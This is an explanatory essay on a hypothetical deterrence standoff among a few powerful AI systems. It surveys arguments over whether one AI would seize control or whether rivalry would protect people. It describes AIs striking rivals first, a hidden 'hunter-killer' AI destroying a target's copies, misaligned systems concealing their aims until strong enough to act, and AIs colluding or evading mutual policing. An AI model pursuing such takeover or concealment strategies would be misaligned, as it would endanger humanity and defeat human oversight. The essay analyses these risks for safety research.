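# Balance of power between a few very powerful AI systems, and its effect on catastrophic risk

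## What a standoff between powerful AI systems would be

A standoff between powerful AI systems is a possible future in which a few very capable systems could badly hurt one another and none could safely get rid of the rest. For example, three systems might run in data centres in different countries. System A has gained access to the power supply and cooling of the buildings where B and C run, and could shut most of them down in an afternoon. B and C have done the same to A. Each also keeps spare copies of itself in places the others have only partly mapped, and those copies would strike back if the main system were shut down. An attack by A would very probably cripple B, but it would also very probably ruin A within hours. So none of them attacks, and all three go on building, probing and hiding. Meanwhile, people depend on power grids and hospitals that a fight between the systems would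 take down.

No such standoff exists yet. The obvious comparison is the Cold War, and the main question is whether a balance of power between AI systems would make catastrophe (mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control) more or less likely than if one system took charge.

### The basic terms

A standoff between powerful AI systems would be a lasting balance among a few parties, each able to do severe harm. It is a special case of a multipolar outcome. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, calls an outcome unipolar when a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being, shapes the future, and multipolar when several do so, by cooperating or by fighting. A group of systems that always acts together also counts as unipolar, because it controls events as completely as a single system would. *Multipolar Scenarios*,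 a glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a multipolar outcome more loosely, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition, a world of a billion modest AI assistants, none able to do much damage, would be multipolar, but it would not be a standoff.

To win, a system would need a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, and it means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and keep doing so. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines it more strictly, as having an effective answer to every move opponents could make. By that definition, A could win almost every exchange and still lack the advantage if it had no answer to retaliation by B. The forum essay *Narrow AI Nanny* uses Kaj Sotala's term "major strategic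 advantage" for a lesser lead, which an AI might confer before it reached superintelligence. A system could hold a major advantage for years and remain in a standoff, much as a country with twice its rival's warheads may still not dare to use them.

Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff, the rise is so fast that others cannot respond in time. People usually expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, where AI does the work of improving AI and each gain speeds up the next. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, expect more superintelligent systems to coexist if takeoff is slower, because competitors have time to emerge. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the word differently. For them, takeoff ends once a system acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack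 or a defence, which might happen well before it is superintelligent. This is arguably the threshold that matters for a standoff, since two systems could wreck each other long before either had finished improving.

An AI system is aligned with the people it affects if its aims match what they would want, and it can be aligned with some of them but not others. A system that perfectly obeys a general who wants a city destroyed is aligned with the general but badly misaligned with the city's inhabitants. A standoff could involve aligned systems, misaligned ones or a mixture.

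### What counts as one party

The number of parties in a standoff depends on which AI systems act together, not on how many programs are running. A thousand copies of one model that share a goal and coordinate their plans act as one party, or "pole". Two models from different companies would also make one pole if they could reliably act together. Two armies might rent the same model and use its copies against each other, and those copies would then belong to two poles despite having the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

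Physics and computer science limit how closely scattered copies of an AI system can coordinate. Takahashi points out that, because of the speed of light, the farther apart an agent's parts are, the longer it must take to make any decision that draws on all of them. An agent can try to avoid this delay by placing copies of itself around the world in advance and letting them settle matters among themselves, but two theorems about distributed computing then apply. Under the CAP theorem, no design can guarantee all three of these properties at once: every node has the same information, every node keeps responding, and the system survives a break in the network. Fischer and colleagues showed in 1985 that a single failed process can prevent a group from reaching agreement in finite time. Takahashi adds that these difficulties are often avoidable in practice if the system can wait long enough for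 failures to clear.

A system under attack might be unable to wait. If B's strike cuts the links between A's copies, each copy must either do nothing until contact returns or act on partial information. The copies would still have the same goals, but they might act differently, and some might retaliate against the wrong party. Takahashi's argument implies a limit on how fast a dispersed agent can respond as a unit. It does not show that copies would turn on one another, but it does imply that a pole that acts as a unit in quiet times could fail to do so in a crisis.

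Several powerful AI systems can also act as a single power. Turchin and colleagues describe a "Multipolar Singleton", using Bostrom's word for a single power that controls the world. In this arrangement, many superhuman AIs with different final goals constantly negotiate and trade, have a peaceful way to settle disputes, and jointly police the world against any newcomer that tries to grow without limit. A human dealing with them from outside might find only one party, even though the AIs remain distinct from one another.

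### What the Cold War contributes

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured its security mainly against the other, and each could destroy the other's cities. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction (MAD), because whoever started a nuclear war would be destroyed too. MAD is an extreme form of deterrence, which prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain.

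A standoff depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a rival's best attack. A large arsenal is not enough, because a thousand missiles in the open do not deter an enemy that can destroy them all in the first ten minutes. Nuclear powers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos mainly so that they would survive such an attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much whether each side's forces could survive an attack and retaliate. In this example, a side loses nothing in peace, 10 units if it strikes first and disarms the enemy, and 100 if the enemy does the same to it. If a side thinks its chance of being attacked is *p*, its average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first becomes the better choice once *p* passes 10 percent. If both sides had a secure second strike, striking first would no longer disarm the enemy, and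 the loss from it might be 95 units. Striking first would then be the better choice only if *p* were above 95 percent.

In the vulnerable case, fear also reinforces itself. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation. If B grows a little more nervous, it becomes a little more likely to strike, which raises A's estimate of *p* and gives B more reason to be nervous. Two sides that both prefer peace can reach war this way. A technology that threatens the other side's retaliatory forces is therefore dangerous even if the power that holds it has no wish to attack, and AI well short of superintelligence could be such a technology. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI built to calculate nuclear war scenarios might let an existing nuclear superpower strike with a high probability of no retaliation.

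Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that an actor who realises that someone else will soon be able to take over the world has an interest in destroying that rival first. This holds even if the feared system is impossible to build, as long as people think it possible. Turchin and colleagues find a precedent in the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that merely building a doomsday bomb could provoke an enemy more than a nuclear attack would. An AI known to be intended to stop all other AIs would put its neighbours in a similar position.

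### Rivalry between states, companies and AI systems

Discussions of "AI rivalry" often treat contests between different kinds of parties as one. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two barely controlled races, one between around five companies (perhaps just two, at most a dozen) and one between the two superpowers. In both, people are competing to get AI, so neither is a contest between AI systems.

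States compete for security and influence, and governments decide whether to attack. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* is about near-parity in AI between the United States and China, although its title could suggest AI systems holding one another in check. It treats near-parity as good news because both countries would have to agree to any scheme of global governance. In the forum essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the poles are also nations. In its unipolar scenario, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage, for instance after reaching superintelligence in secret, and uses it to control the future.

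Companies compete for customers, investment, staff and the prestige of being first. They can bankrupt one another, but nobody expects them to threaten one another with mass destruction, so deterrence is a poor description of their rivalry. Their rivalry matters to a standoff mainly because it helps determine how many powerful systems exist, how far apart in time they arrive, and how carefully their builders test them.

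The contest in the opening example is between the AI systems themselves, each pursuing its own aims. A workable test of whether an AI is a party to a conflict is whose aims decide whether an attack happens. If a government orders its AI to disable a foreign data centre, the conflict is between two states and the AI is a weapon. The AI becomes a party if it does this unasked, to protect a plan its government doesn't know about. We can therefore infer rather little about deterrence between two AI systems from deterrence between two governments, because the systems may value different things, survive different kinds of damage and answer to nobody.

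A standoff between AI systems could also be a standoff between states. Turchin and colleagues think that states might gradually turn into "AI-states" during a takeoff lasting years, keeping most of their laws, people and territory, and that the result could be a bipolar world like that of the Cold War. They also point out that a first AI built in the United States to prevent others would have to stop one in China, and that this could count as an act of war. The conflict would then involve two nuclear powers as well as their AI systems.

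### How the idea developed

The modern argument over one AI or many dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. The central question was whether an AI could improve itself so quickly ("foom") that its makers' competitors would no longer matter.

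Bostrom's 2014 book has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, much of it about economics. He did not assume that a world with several superintelligences would stay that way. A reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), gives two ways a singleton could form later. A second technological leap might give one system a decisive advantage, or the parties might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. Takahashi raises the same worry. In his multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside pressures keep any system from becoming dominant, but one could still break through, and the standoff lasts only as long as the restraint holds. In his ecosystem scenario, limits on machine intelligence put dominance out of reach for every system.

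Turchin, Denkenberger and Green's survey sorts possible futures by the number of AIs in them. The lowest class is a "semi-stable" arrangement of two AI sovereigns, which the survey calls a Cold War. A sovereign is a superintelligent system that acts independently on a global scale. The survey lists three features of this case (a tight arms race, the evolution of military AI and a posture of mutually assured destruction) and does not analyse it further. The next class has several to dozens of sovereigns, which resemble today's nation-states and may have descended from them or from large companies. Another has thousands to billions of AIs, none much above human level, which deal with each other much as people do. The last has an almost uncountable number of AIs, more like a medium spread through everything than a population of agents.

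The paper cites Stanisław Lem's *The Investigation* (1959) here, but that is a detective novel, and the web link printed beside the title belongs to a paediatrics journal. Whatever source was intended, the paper supports "semi-stable" only with an analogy. It also lists the case among worlds where AI sovereigns defend better than they attack, even though under mutually assured destruction neither side can protect what it values most. The two fit together only if the retaliatory forces are easy to protect and nearly everything else is not.

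People disagree about whether any such balance could last. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the first post in a planned blog series that its author calls highly speculative, contrasts a single all-controlling AI with a "stable-ish equilibrium" of several. In the forum discussion *Pause at least after unipolarity*, one commenter argues that history tends towards a single power in the long run. Another, drawing on Richard Ngo, suspects that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. This commenter cites Bertrand Russell's failed 1950 prediction that by 2000 the world would be ruined by war, under one government or sharply reduced in population.

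### Four positions

Some writers expect the first system to pull ahead to disable or absorb its rivals before a balance could form. Others think rivalry would protect people, because no system could seize everything while the rest were able to stop it, and some of the rest might side with humanity. More pessimistic writers think the rivalry would end in a ruinous war between the systems, or would push their builders to sacrifice safety for speed long before that. Still others expect capable systems to see that war is wasteful and agree on a bargain that leaves humans worse off.

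## The view that one system would win

People who hold this view expect one AI system, or one group of copies, to take control before a standoff could form or soon afterwards, though they accept that the world may contain millions of AI systems.

### Why one system might pull far ahead

Yudkowsky's case in the 2008 debate starts from the observation that human brains have always done the research and have hardly changed. Better tools made scientists more productive, but no scientist could use a discovery to build herself a better brain. An AI that understood AI research could use its discoveries to improve its own intelligence. Progress already looks roughly exponential with unchanging brains, so Yudkowsky expected it to become faster than exponential once the researcher could improve itself.

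Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months while people do the research. If computers take over the research and each doubling halves the time to the next, the doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into three years. After 31.5 months the leader has completed three doublings, while a rival that started six months later has completed one. Physical limits would stop any real process from continuing like this for long, and later improvements may be harder to find.

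Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to explain why the change might come suddenly. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In an AI, it would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, including the first. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Fermi's reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died down. If AI works this way, years of modest progress are a poor guide to what comes next. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, since a reactor repeats one reaction while an AI has to find a new improvement each time. The analogy therefore can't show that *k* would stay above 1 after the easy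 improvements had run out.

Software also has advantages over people in speed and copying. Yudkowsky estimated that neurons run at no more than about a hundred cycles a second, and he believed machines could think orders of magnitude faster. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, pointed out that an emulation (a software copy of a human brain) could be trained once and then copied any number of times. A slightly more productive version could outbid the others for hardware until it had replaced them all, so a world with millions of AIs could end up with only copies of one. Shulman added that if owners could make emulations obedient enough to accept their own deletion, someone could use an equally obedient population to take control of the world.

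Improvements would not give one project a lead if they all spread at once to its competitors, but Yudkowsky thought most would stay where they were made. In 2008, programmers rarely transferred what one AI program had learned to another, because different designs store knowledge in different ways. Even two copies of the same program would form their own concepts if they learned separately, and would have trouble exchanging them. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code. He thought that by the time AIs could overcome this, they would be able to do AI research themselves, and a takeoff would probably have started already. His evidence came from a field where competing projects used designs with little in common, so the argument is weaker if the leading projects share a design or can learn from one another's output.

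### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought history offered a rough test of this view. He imagined a firm called UberTool that keeps its inventions secret, uses them to invent better ones, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing any existing firm. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A secretive project cuts itself off from much of that community.

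The two also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans left chimpanzees far behind within a few million years of the two lineages splitting. Hanson answered that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy the human improvements. Farming and industry spread by imitation as well as conquest, and their pioneers gained a much smaller lead over everyone else. He therefore asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others, and why even an unfriendly AI would not use them to trade rather than go to war.

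Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's computer mouse was nothing like a bigger prefrontal cortex. This seems right, because Engelbart's tools still depended on unchanged human brains. But it also means that history contains no clear example of the process Yudkowsky described, so he and Hanson were both arguing from analogies.

Yudkowsky said it would count somewhat against his view if programmers pushed a system smoothly up to average human ability, using a lot of hardware and little contribution from the system itself. Language models reached their present abilities largely in this way. He predicted more firmly that such a system could not keep improving smoothly past the smartest humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. It is not yet known whether he was right about that.

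### From a lead to control

Bostrom asked what the leader could do with its lead. According to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), which summarises the relevant chapter of his book, leading projects in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. The faster AI systems improve, the more such a lead matters. If ability doubles every three months, a system with a three-month lead is twice as capable as its rival, but if ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable. A second project could therefore begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence.

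A system with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to stop every other AI programme by force. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), this would make its dominance permanent. A system could have a motive to do this without hatred or a taste for power, because a rival of similar ability is one of the few things that could stop it from reaching its goal, whether that is curing diseases or calculating digits of pi. It would not have to destroy all the others. One reader of KatjaGrace's summary suggested that a ruling AI could leave plenty of other intelligences running and step in only when one became too powerful. The world would still be unipolar in that case, even with many AIs in it.

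Human groups do not always use a decisive advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* notes that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Americans seriously discussed threatening the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike, and carrying it out if necessary, but they never did so. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because it might be less averse to risk. Suppose an AI cares only about its share of the world's resources, and sharing with a rival would give it 40 percent. It would prefer a coin flip between everything and nothing, which is worth 50 percent on average. Most governments would not take that gamble, and an AI whose goal needed few resources would have no reason to.

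The atomic example is also open to doubt. Another of KatjaGrace's readers noted that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have defeated it.

### Why a leader might strike early

A temporary lead gives its holder a reason to hurry. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first sufficiently powerful AI, if it knew it was first, would want to attack every potential rival as soon as it could, since any of them might later block its plans. (A later section takes up their model of whether the attack would come in time.)

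The reasoning can apply even to a leader that would prefer to share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values peaceful sharing at 90, control after a fight at 80 and defeat at zero. If it attacks now, it has a 90 percent chance of winning, so attacking is worth 72 on average. If it waits, the rival catches up, and the leader gets 90 only if the rival then leaves it alone. Waiting is better only if the leader thinks the chance of that is above 80 percent. Attacking would be far less attractive if the rival had a secure second strike.

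A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the argument much further. In this account, the attacking AI would hide while it mapped its target's processors, backups and methods of copying itself. It would then destroy them all in one strike that might last seconds, using hacked robots, drones or deceived people to reach machines that are not connected to any network. The target's developers would see only an unexplained system failure. Agreements between AIs would offer no protection, because a single "hunter-killer" that refused to cooperate would force the others to strike first. The winner would then turn on humans, because they could build new rivals.

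This argument is speculative, as the essay says, and incomplete. It assumes that the attacker will delay until it can reach every copy of its target. If the attacker is never sure that it can, it will keep delaying, and the two systems will be in a standoff. The essay suggests that the stronger system could instead suppress and hunt the surviving copies over time, but that assumes the copies could not do much damage while hiding. The essay also compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons. Fear did drive that arms race, but the nuclear powers did not eliminate one another.

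### Winning without a hard takeoff

Several writers think one system could win even if progress were gradual. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) points out that an attacker needs only some offensive ability that overcomes the other side's defences. His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at production and logistics. It releases plagues that devastate human society, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over what people have abandoned. If attacking is easier than defending, a small edge in one crucial field could be enough.

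The size of the advantage an AI needs to take over depends partly on what it values. An AI that cares about living people has to take over without killing them, which may require more skill. An AI that still relies on power stations run by humans would endanger itself by killing the people who run them. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate danger might attack anyway, without knowing whether it could rebuild.

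Sotala was writing about one AI against humanity, and the argument does not fully apply to a contest between AIs. A plague would not infect a rival system, though it could kill the technicians and power workers the rival depended on. The critical technology against another AI might be cyberattack, or a way of finding hidden copies of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a different argument in 2019, based on the length of technological leads. A country with a 30-year technological lead during the industrial era could probably have conquered everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he thought a company that kept its discoveries secret could maintain one.

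Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Say a company has 100 secret ideas and its competitors need a year to find 100 ideas. If general progress becomes ten times faster, they need only about five weeks, so the company must hoard ideas ten times as fast to stay a year ahead. If most of its progress comes from public research, its competitors speed up along with it. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

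He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. He also thought leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research, which would help a secretive project. And a small group need not defeat a government in war if it can take control of it from inside, for example through AI-assisted lobbying. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, he made a similar point about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred Spaniards won with the help of many local allies, and an AI could likewise advise one human faction and end up in charge after the war.

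A third slow route is to accumulate resources. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same post, doubted that a small project could get far this way, because new technologies usually spread and bigger groups overtake smaller ones. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader replied that the team could also steal resources faster than the economy grew, set up other AIs to take the blame, and make it harder for its opponents to work together. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of a rich AI company than to let it rob everyone else. He allowed that a sudden change in what counts as valuable, such as AI research capacity becoming the world's most important resource, could take a company from 0.01 percent of the world's resources to 90 percent.

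### What it would mean for safety

If one system wins, the outcome for humanity depends almost entirely on whether that system is aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who prefer a world with several systems, give an example in which each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. With a single winner, humanity's chance of a safe outcome is then also roughly 10 percent. People could not try again, because a misaligned winner could prevent any correction. Yudkowsky concluded that people must design the first superintelligence with great care, since almost any goal chosen carelessly would lead it to remake the world into something worthless to humans. He also did not think free exchange between AIs would save people, because humans could not install the improvements that AIs traded with one another and would fall behind the whole AI economy.

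Competition makes the careful design harder. Yudkowsky expected a safe system to improve more slowly in one respect, because it would have to check that each change to itself preserved its goals. A team that skipped the checks might finish first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that at most one party can win a race to superintelligence, and the winner might not be the United States. Even the winning country might not control what it had built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so it could be a fundamentally flawed way to gain a decisive advantage.

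An aligned winner could still be a disaster for most people if it were aligned with only a few. *The three main doctrines* describes how an engineer or a cyberattacker could plant a backdoor in a superintelligent system and use it to carry out a coup.

### What the view has to assume

For one system to win, it must be far enough ahead of its competitors when it acts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that an advanced system might easily dominate anyone using today's AI but still be unable to dominate a competitor one step behind it. The view therefore holds only if there is a large jump between one generation and the next, or a long gap before the second system arrives. The leader must also keep its secrets, but current cybersecurity cannot prevent states from stealing AI models, according to the same paper.

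To win, the leader must also be able to survive attacks by others. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner might have to be safe from both existing and future attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this to states, arguing that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) mentions that this could happen through a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide. An AI system attacking another would have to find or disable its rival's hidden copies.

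A leader can win only if others fail to stop it in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments may attack if they fear a rival is about to gain a monopoly on power. To avoid this, the leader would have to hide the size of its lead, or turn a modest lead into a decisive one before anyone could respond.

Finally, the leader must expect to gain more from control than from trading with its rivals. Yudkowsky answered Hanson's question about trade by arguing that humans would be too slow and unreliable to be worth dealing with. That answer is much less convincing for a second AI nearly as capable as the first.

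## The view that rivalry protects people

People may be safer if a second powerful AI system survives than they would be under a single winner. Writers who hold this view give several separate arguments for it, but most of these writers imagine a world with dozens, thousands or even billions of AIs, whereas a standoff would have two or three. Some of the arguments work just as well with so few systems, while others are much weaker.

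### Spreading the bets

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a single winner that has a 10 percent chance of being aligned to a large population of superintelligent systems, about 10 percent of which would be aligned. If there were 100 systems, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, at least five would be aligned about 98 percent of the time. They think people could survive even if most systems were misaligned, as long as the aligned ones made up a "critical mass", but they do not say how many that would take.

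Three systems are too few for the averages to be reliable. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, well above the 10 percent for a single system. But the chance that at least two are aligned is only 2.8 percent, so the argument depends on what one aligned system could do against two misaligned ones. Suppose people are safe if two or more are aligned and lost if none is, and let *q* be the chance that a lone aligned system can protect them. The total chance of safety is then 2.8 percent plus *q* times 24.3 percent (the chance that exactly one is aligned). This exceeds 10 percent only if *q* is above about 30 percent.

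It is hard to say whether *q* would be that high. A lone aligned system would not have to defeat the other two if it had a secure second strike, because it could threaten to retaliate against whichever of them harmed people. The United States made a similar promise to its allies during the Cold War, and many Europeans doubted that it would risk New York to avenge Paris. The aligned system might also be the weakest of the three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the possibility of an "alignment tax", where the extra constraints on an aligned system make it slightly less capable than a misaligned one. And if attacking is so easy that any single system could kill everyone, people need all three to be aligned. If each has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, all three are aligned only 73 percent of the time, so a single system with the same 90 percent chance would be safer.

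All these figures assume that each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. Say three companies use the same training method, which has a 10 percent chance of producing aligned systems. Then either all three systems are aligned or none is, and the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks many models may share similar training and alignment methods and could therefore fail together, according to a summary on the website Architecture of Quiet.

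The one advantage of a shared method is that if it works, it works for every system. If people needed a majority of the three systems on their side, they would have a 10 percent chance with identical systems and only a 2.8 percent chance with independent ones.

Developers could make the systems' chances of being aligned more independent by using different designs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that different AIs might have more to trade and be harder for one attacker to disable, but they accept that a strategy for aligning one design might not work on another. If variety cut each system's chance of being aligned from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, three independent systems would offer about a 10 percent chance of at least one being aligned, no better than a single system at the original odds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for several systems tentative. Their main reply to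 such doubts is that a world with several powers offers routes to safety that don't depend on whether one particular system turns out to be aligned.

### AIs that police one another

One way rivalry could protect people is by leading the systems to stop each other from taking over. Turchin and colleagues think the AIs in their "Multipolar Singleton" could do this by forming a "net" that works like an immune system stopping a cancerous cell from multiplying. The members of the net would watch one another closely, and together they would be much more intelligent than any one rogue. Because their goals differ, a mistake in one system's goal would not determine the outcome by itself.

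The net could grow out of an open network of AI teams that share their ideas, data and results. No team would then get far ahead of the others, and the rest would notice if one stopped sharing. In 1939, for example, German scientists stopped publishing articles about uranium, which was a hint that they were working on a bomb. The network might also control the easy first steps in self-improvement, such as buying up hardware, and so slow a rogue down.

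Bostrom objected that openness could speed up dangerous research. Turchin and colleagues raise another problem, that an AI might do something locally that killed everybody before the others could react, such as making a virus or a very large cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon meant to spread lasting fallout). They reply that many AIs would probably have enough control over one another to prevent this or contain the damage. This seems optimistic for an attack that takes minutes, unless surveillance is close to perfect.

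The pseudonymous blogger quevivasbien, in *“Redundant” AI alignment*, gives each AI a capability score and supposes that the others can shut down a rogue if their strength exceeds its own. If the others can't combine their strength, only the strongest of them counts, so the most capable AI can always escape and adding more AIs does not help. If they can combine it perfectly, adding AIs quickly makes escape less likely. When the scores are random and spread evenly between zero and one, the chance that the strongest of *n* AIs outweighs all the rest together is 1/(*n* − 1)!, which is 100 percent for two AIs, 50 percent for three, 17 percent for four and 4 percent for five.

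In this model, two systems can't restrain each other, because the stronger one always wins. But the model leaves out retaliation. Even if the weaker system can't shut down the stronger one, it may be able to do enough damage to deter an attack.

Coordination also reduces the AIs' combined strength, which quevivasbien represents by dividing it by *M* to the power *c*, where *M* is the number of AIs. At *c* = 0.5, four equal AIs are only twice as strong as one, and at *c* = 1 they are no stronger. The model uses rough guesses for this and other quantities, including an average 5 percent chance that an AI goes rogue. With 95 percent confidence, the resulting chance of catastrophe is 15 percent or less for ten AIs of similar capability and 1 percent or less for 200. Once the AIs have improved for some time and their capabilities have drifted far apart, a chance above 10 percent remains quite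 likely even with 200. This pattern makes sense even though the inputs are guesses, because a police force of AIs works best when its members are numerous and roughly equal, and they won't stay equal if each improvement multiplies an AI's capability.

The model also assumes that nearly all AIs behave well, whereas in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example nine in ten do not. Misaligned systems might still stop a rogue AI from seizing control, since it would threaten them too, but they would have no particular reason to stop it from harming people.

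In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge explains why even selfish AIs might join forces against a leader. He compares them to players of strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a large empire grows faster than a small one, so its lead should widen until it wins. Human players expect this and ally against the leader, who can beat any one of them but not several at once. Millidge concedes that the effect is weaker in history, because players of games can communicate instantly and mostly care only about winning. His argument also doesn't apply when there are only two AIs, because an alliance against the leader needs at least two others.

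The science fiction writer David Brin wants to create rivalry between AIs deliberately. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that people have only restrained the powerful by setting them against each other, as lawyers are in court or companies in a market. He calls this reciprocal accountability. He expects that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he would reward them for reporting one another, perhaps with extra memory or processing power. Each powerful AI would need a registered identity and a "soul kernel", a core record kept in a specific piece of hardware. People and other AIs could check it, and would refuse to deal with any system that failed. An advantage of the scheme is that the AIs doing the monitoring would improve along with the AIs they monitor. Brin (2026) still describes reciprocal competition as the only method that ever tamed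 human predators, though he ended the earlier essay by admitting he did not know whether it would work for AI.

The main weakness of the comparison with lawyers is that lawyers argue before a judge whom neither side controls, and Brin declines to say what the court for AIs would look like. If there are only two systems and one accuses the other, people may be unable to tell which is lying. With three, two could frame the third, or all three could agree to keep quiet (a later section deals with collusion). The scheme also needs AIs of roughly equal strength, but an informer that wins more processing power becomes stronger. Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, also asks for a diversity of types, designs and minds, which two or three systems could hardly provide.

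### More than one attempt

If a single AI wins, it has to be aligned on the first try, and Millidge thinks people almost never get anything right without feedback. In a world of many AIs, he argues, a badly aligned first system would not matter much, because developers would learn from its faults and better systems would soon replace it. Almost nobody foresaw today's language models, and he thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had tried to work out how to align GPT-4 without seeing it or anything like it. Developers found methods that worked reasonably well after a few years of trial and error on earlier models. Millidge also thinks companies would have less reason to race in a world of many AIs, since those that came second would lose some market share rather than the whole future.

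People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it. A system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act gives them no earlier failure to learn from. Millidge accepts that if attack is much easier than defence, one misaligned AI could do immense damage or take over. But he argues that if defence is at least as easy as attack, a large enough share of aligned AIs could contain a rogue AI and eventually shut it down, much as societies survive having some criminals and sociopaths.

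This answer fits a large population much better than a standoff. In a standoff, nobody can safely shut down a rogue AI, because it can retaliate. If people discover after five years that A is misaligned, they may know exactly what went wrong and how to build something better, and B may agree with them, but they still can't safely remove A. A may also prevent anyone from building its replacement. Millidge himself notes that many of the safeguards that stop a misaligned AI from harming people also stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned competitors. He also worries, like the writers in the next section, that competition might make aligned systems less aligned over time.

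The repeated-attempts argument is therefore strongest before a standoff forms, while developers can still withdraw a bad model and release another. After that, developers may get no more attempts than there are systems.

### People as allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could have some influence even if most of the AI systems were misaligned. Small states often influence larger ones by joining coalitions, and people might do the same among AIs. A reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post by Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, applied the idea to two superintelligent systems at war. People might be unable to control or defeat either system, but could still affect which one won by taking a side.

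This argument is strongest when there are only a few AIs and they are closely matched. Suppose system A has a strength of 50, system B has 48 and people have 3. With people's help B is stronger than A, so both systems have a reason to treat people well. If A has 60 and B has 38, people's help makes no difference. It would also matter little in a world of a thousand AIs, where each side could find stronger allies. Even if the two systems stayed closely matched, people might have less to offer each year as the AIs learned to run power stations and chip factories without them.

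An ally also has to keep its promises after the war. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that two standard causes of war are especially likely between people and AIs. One is poor information, because people find it hard to measure an AI's capabilities or understand how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same facts differently. The other is the commitment problem, where a deal fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it.

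His earlier paper with Kirk-Giannini assumes that, for much the same reasons, AIs would not settle disputes with one another by bargaining unless someone had designed them to tell the truth and keep their word. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the hope that people could be coalition partners, because it is not clear why an AI that would break a bargain with an equal would keep one with a much weaker ally.

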